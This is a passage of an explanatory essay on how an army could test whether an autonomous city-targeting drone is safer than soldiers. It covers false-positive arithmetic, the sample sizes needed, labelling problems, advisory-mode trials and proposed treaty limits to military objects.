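Suppose an army wants a drone that finds and attacks enemy fighters in a city. The drone observes 100,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and correctly marks 90 of them as targets. It also wrongly marks 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 100 people, so more than half of the people it marks are not fighters.

To keep non-fighters to 5 percent of the people it marked, the drone could mark only about five of the 99,900 non-fighters, or 1 in 21,000. By the rule of three, the army would have to test the drone on about 63,000 different non-fighters with no false alarms to show that its error rate was at least that low. It would need more if many of them came from the same streets or appeared in the same video. The army would also have to explain why it was acceptable for five of every 95 people killed to be innocent.

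Deciding who in the videos was a fighter might be harder than collecting them. In a city, testers would often have to rely on intelligence files, as the staff who checked Lavender's lists did, and the files could be wrong. Actors could play fighters and residents, but then the test would partly measure how well the drone recognises the signs that testers told the actors to display. A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight also stops being a lawful target, so a correct identification can become wrong within seconds.

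The human baseline is also harder to measure. Soldiers or police can sometimes follow a suspect, ask neighbours, or make an arrest. A fair comparison would have to include the people they decided not to shoot, whom combat records seldom mention. Decisions are also often less urgent than aboard a ship. When nobody is in immediate danger, an extra hour of checking may save a civilian, though it may also let a target escape.

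On present evidence, an army couldn't justify letting the drone attack people by itself by claiming it would be safer than soldiers. The army could still test the software in an advisory role, at first hiding its recommendations from the analysts who choose targets. If the results were good, a trial with crews could show whether seeing the recommendations improved their decisions or just made them approve more attacks. A live trial would need investigators who could reach strike sites and speak to witnesses, which is often impossible while fighting continues. Fighters would also change how they dress and travel, so the evidence could go out of date sooner than it would for a ship.

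The ICRC's proposed treaty would prohibit the drone and limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The UN experts' December draft includes a similar restriction to military objects. Such limits would also make the safety claim easier to test, because investigators can usually establish afterwards whether a wrecked vehicle was a tank, though they would still have to count the people around it.
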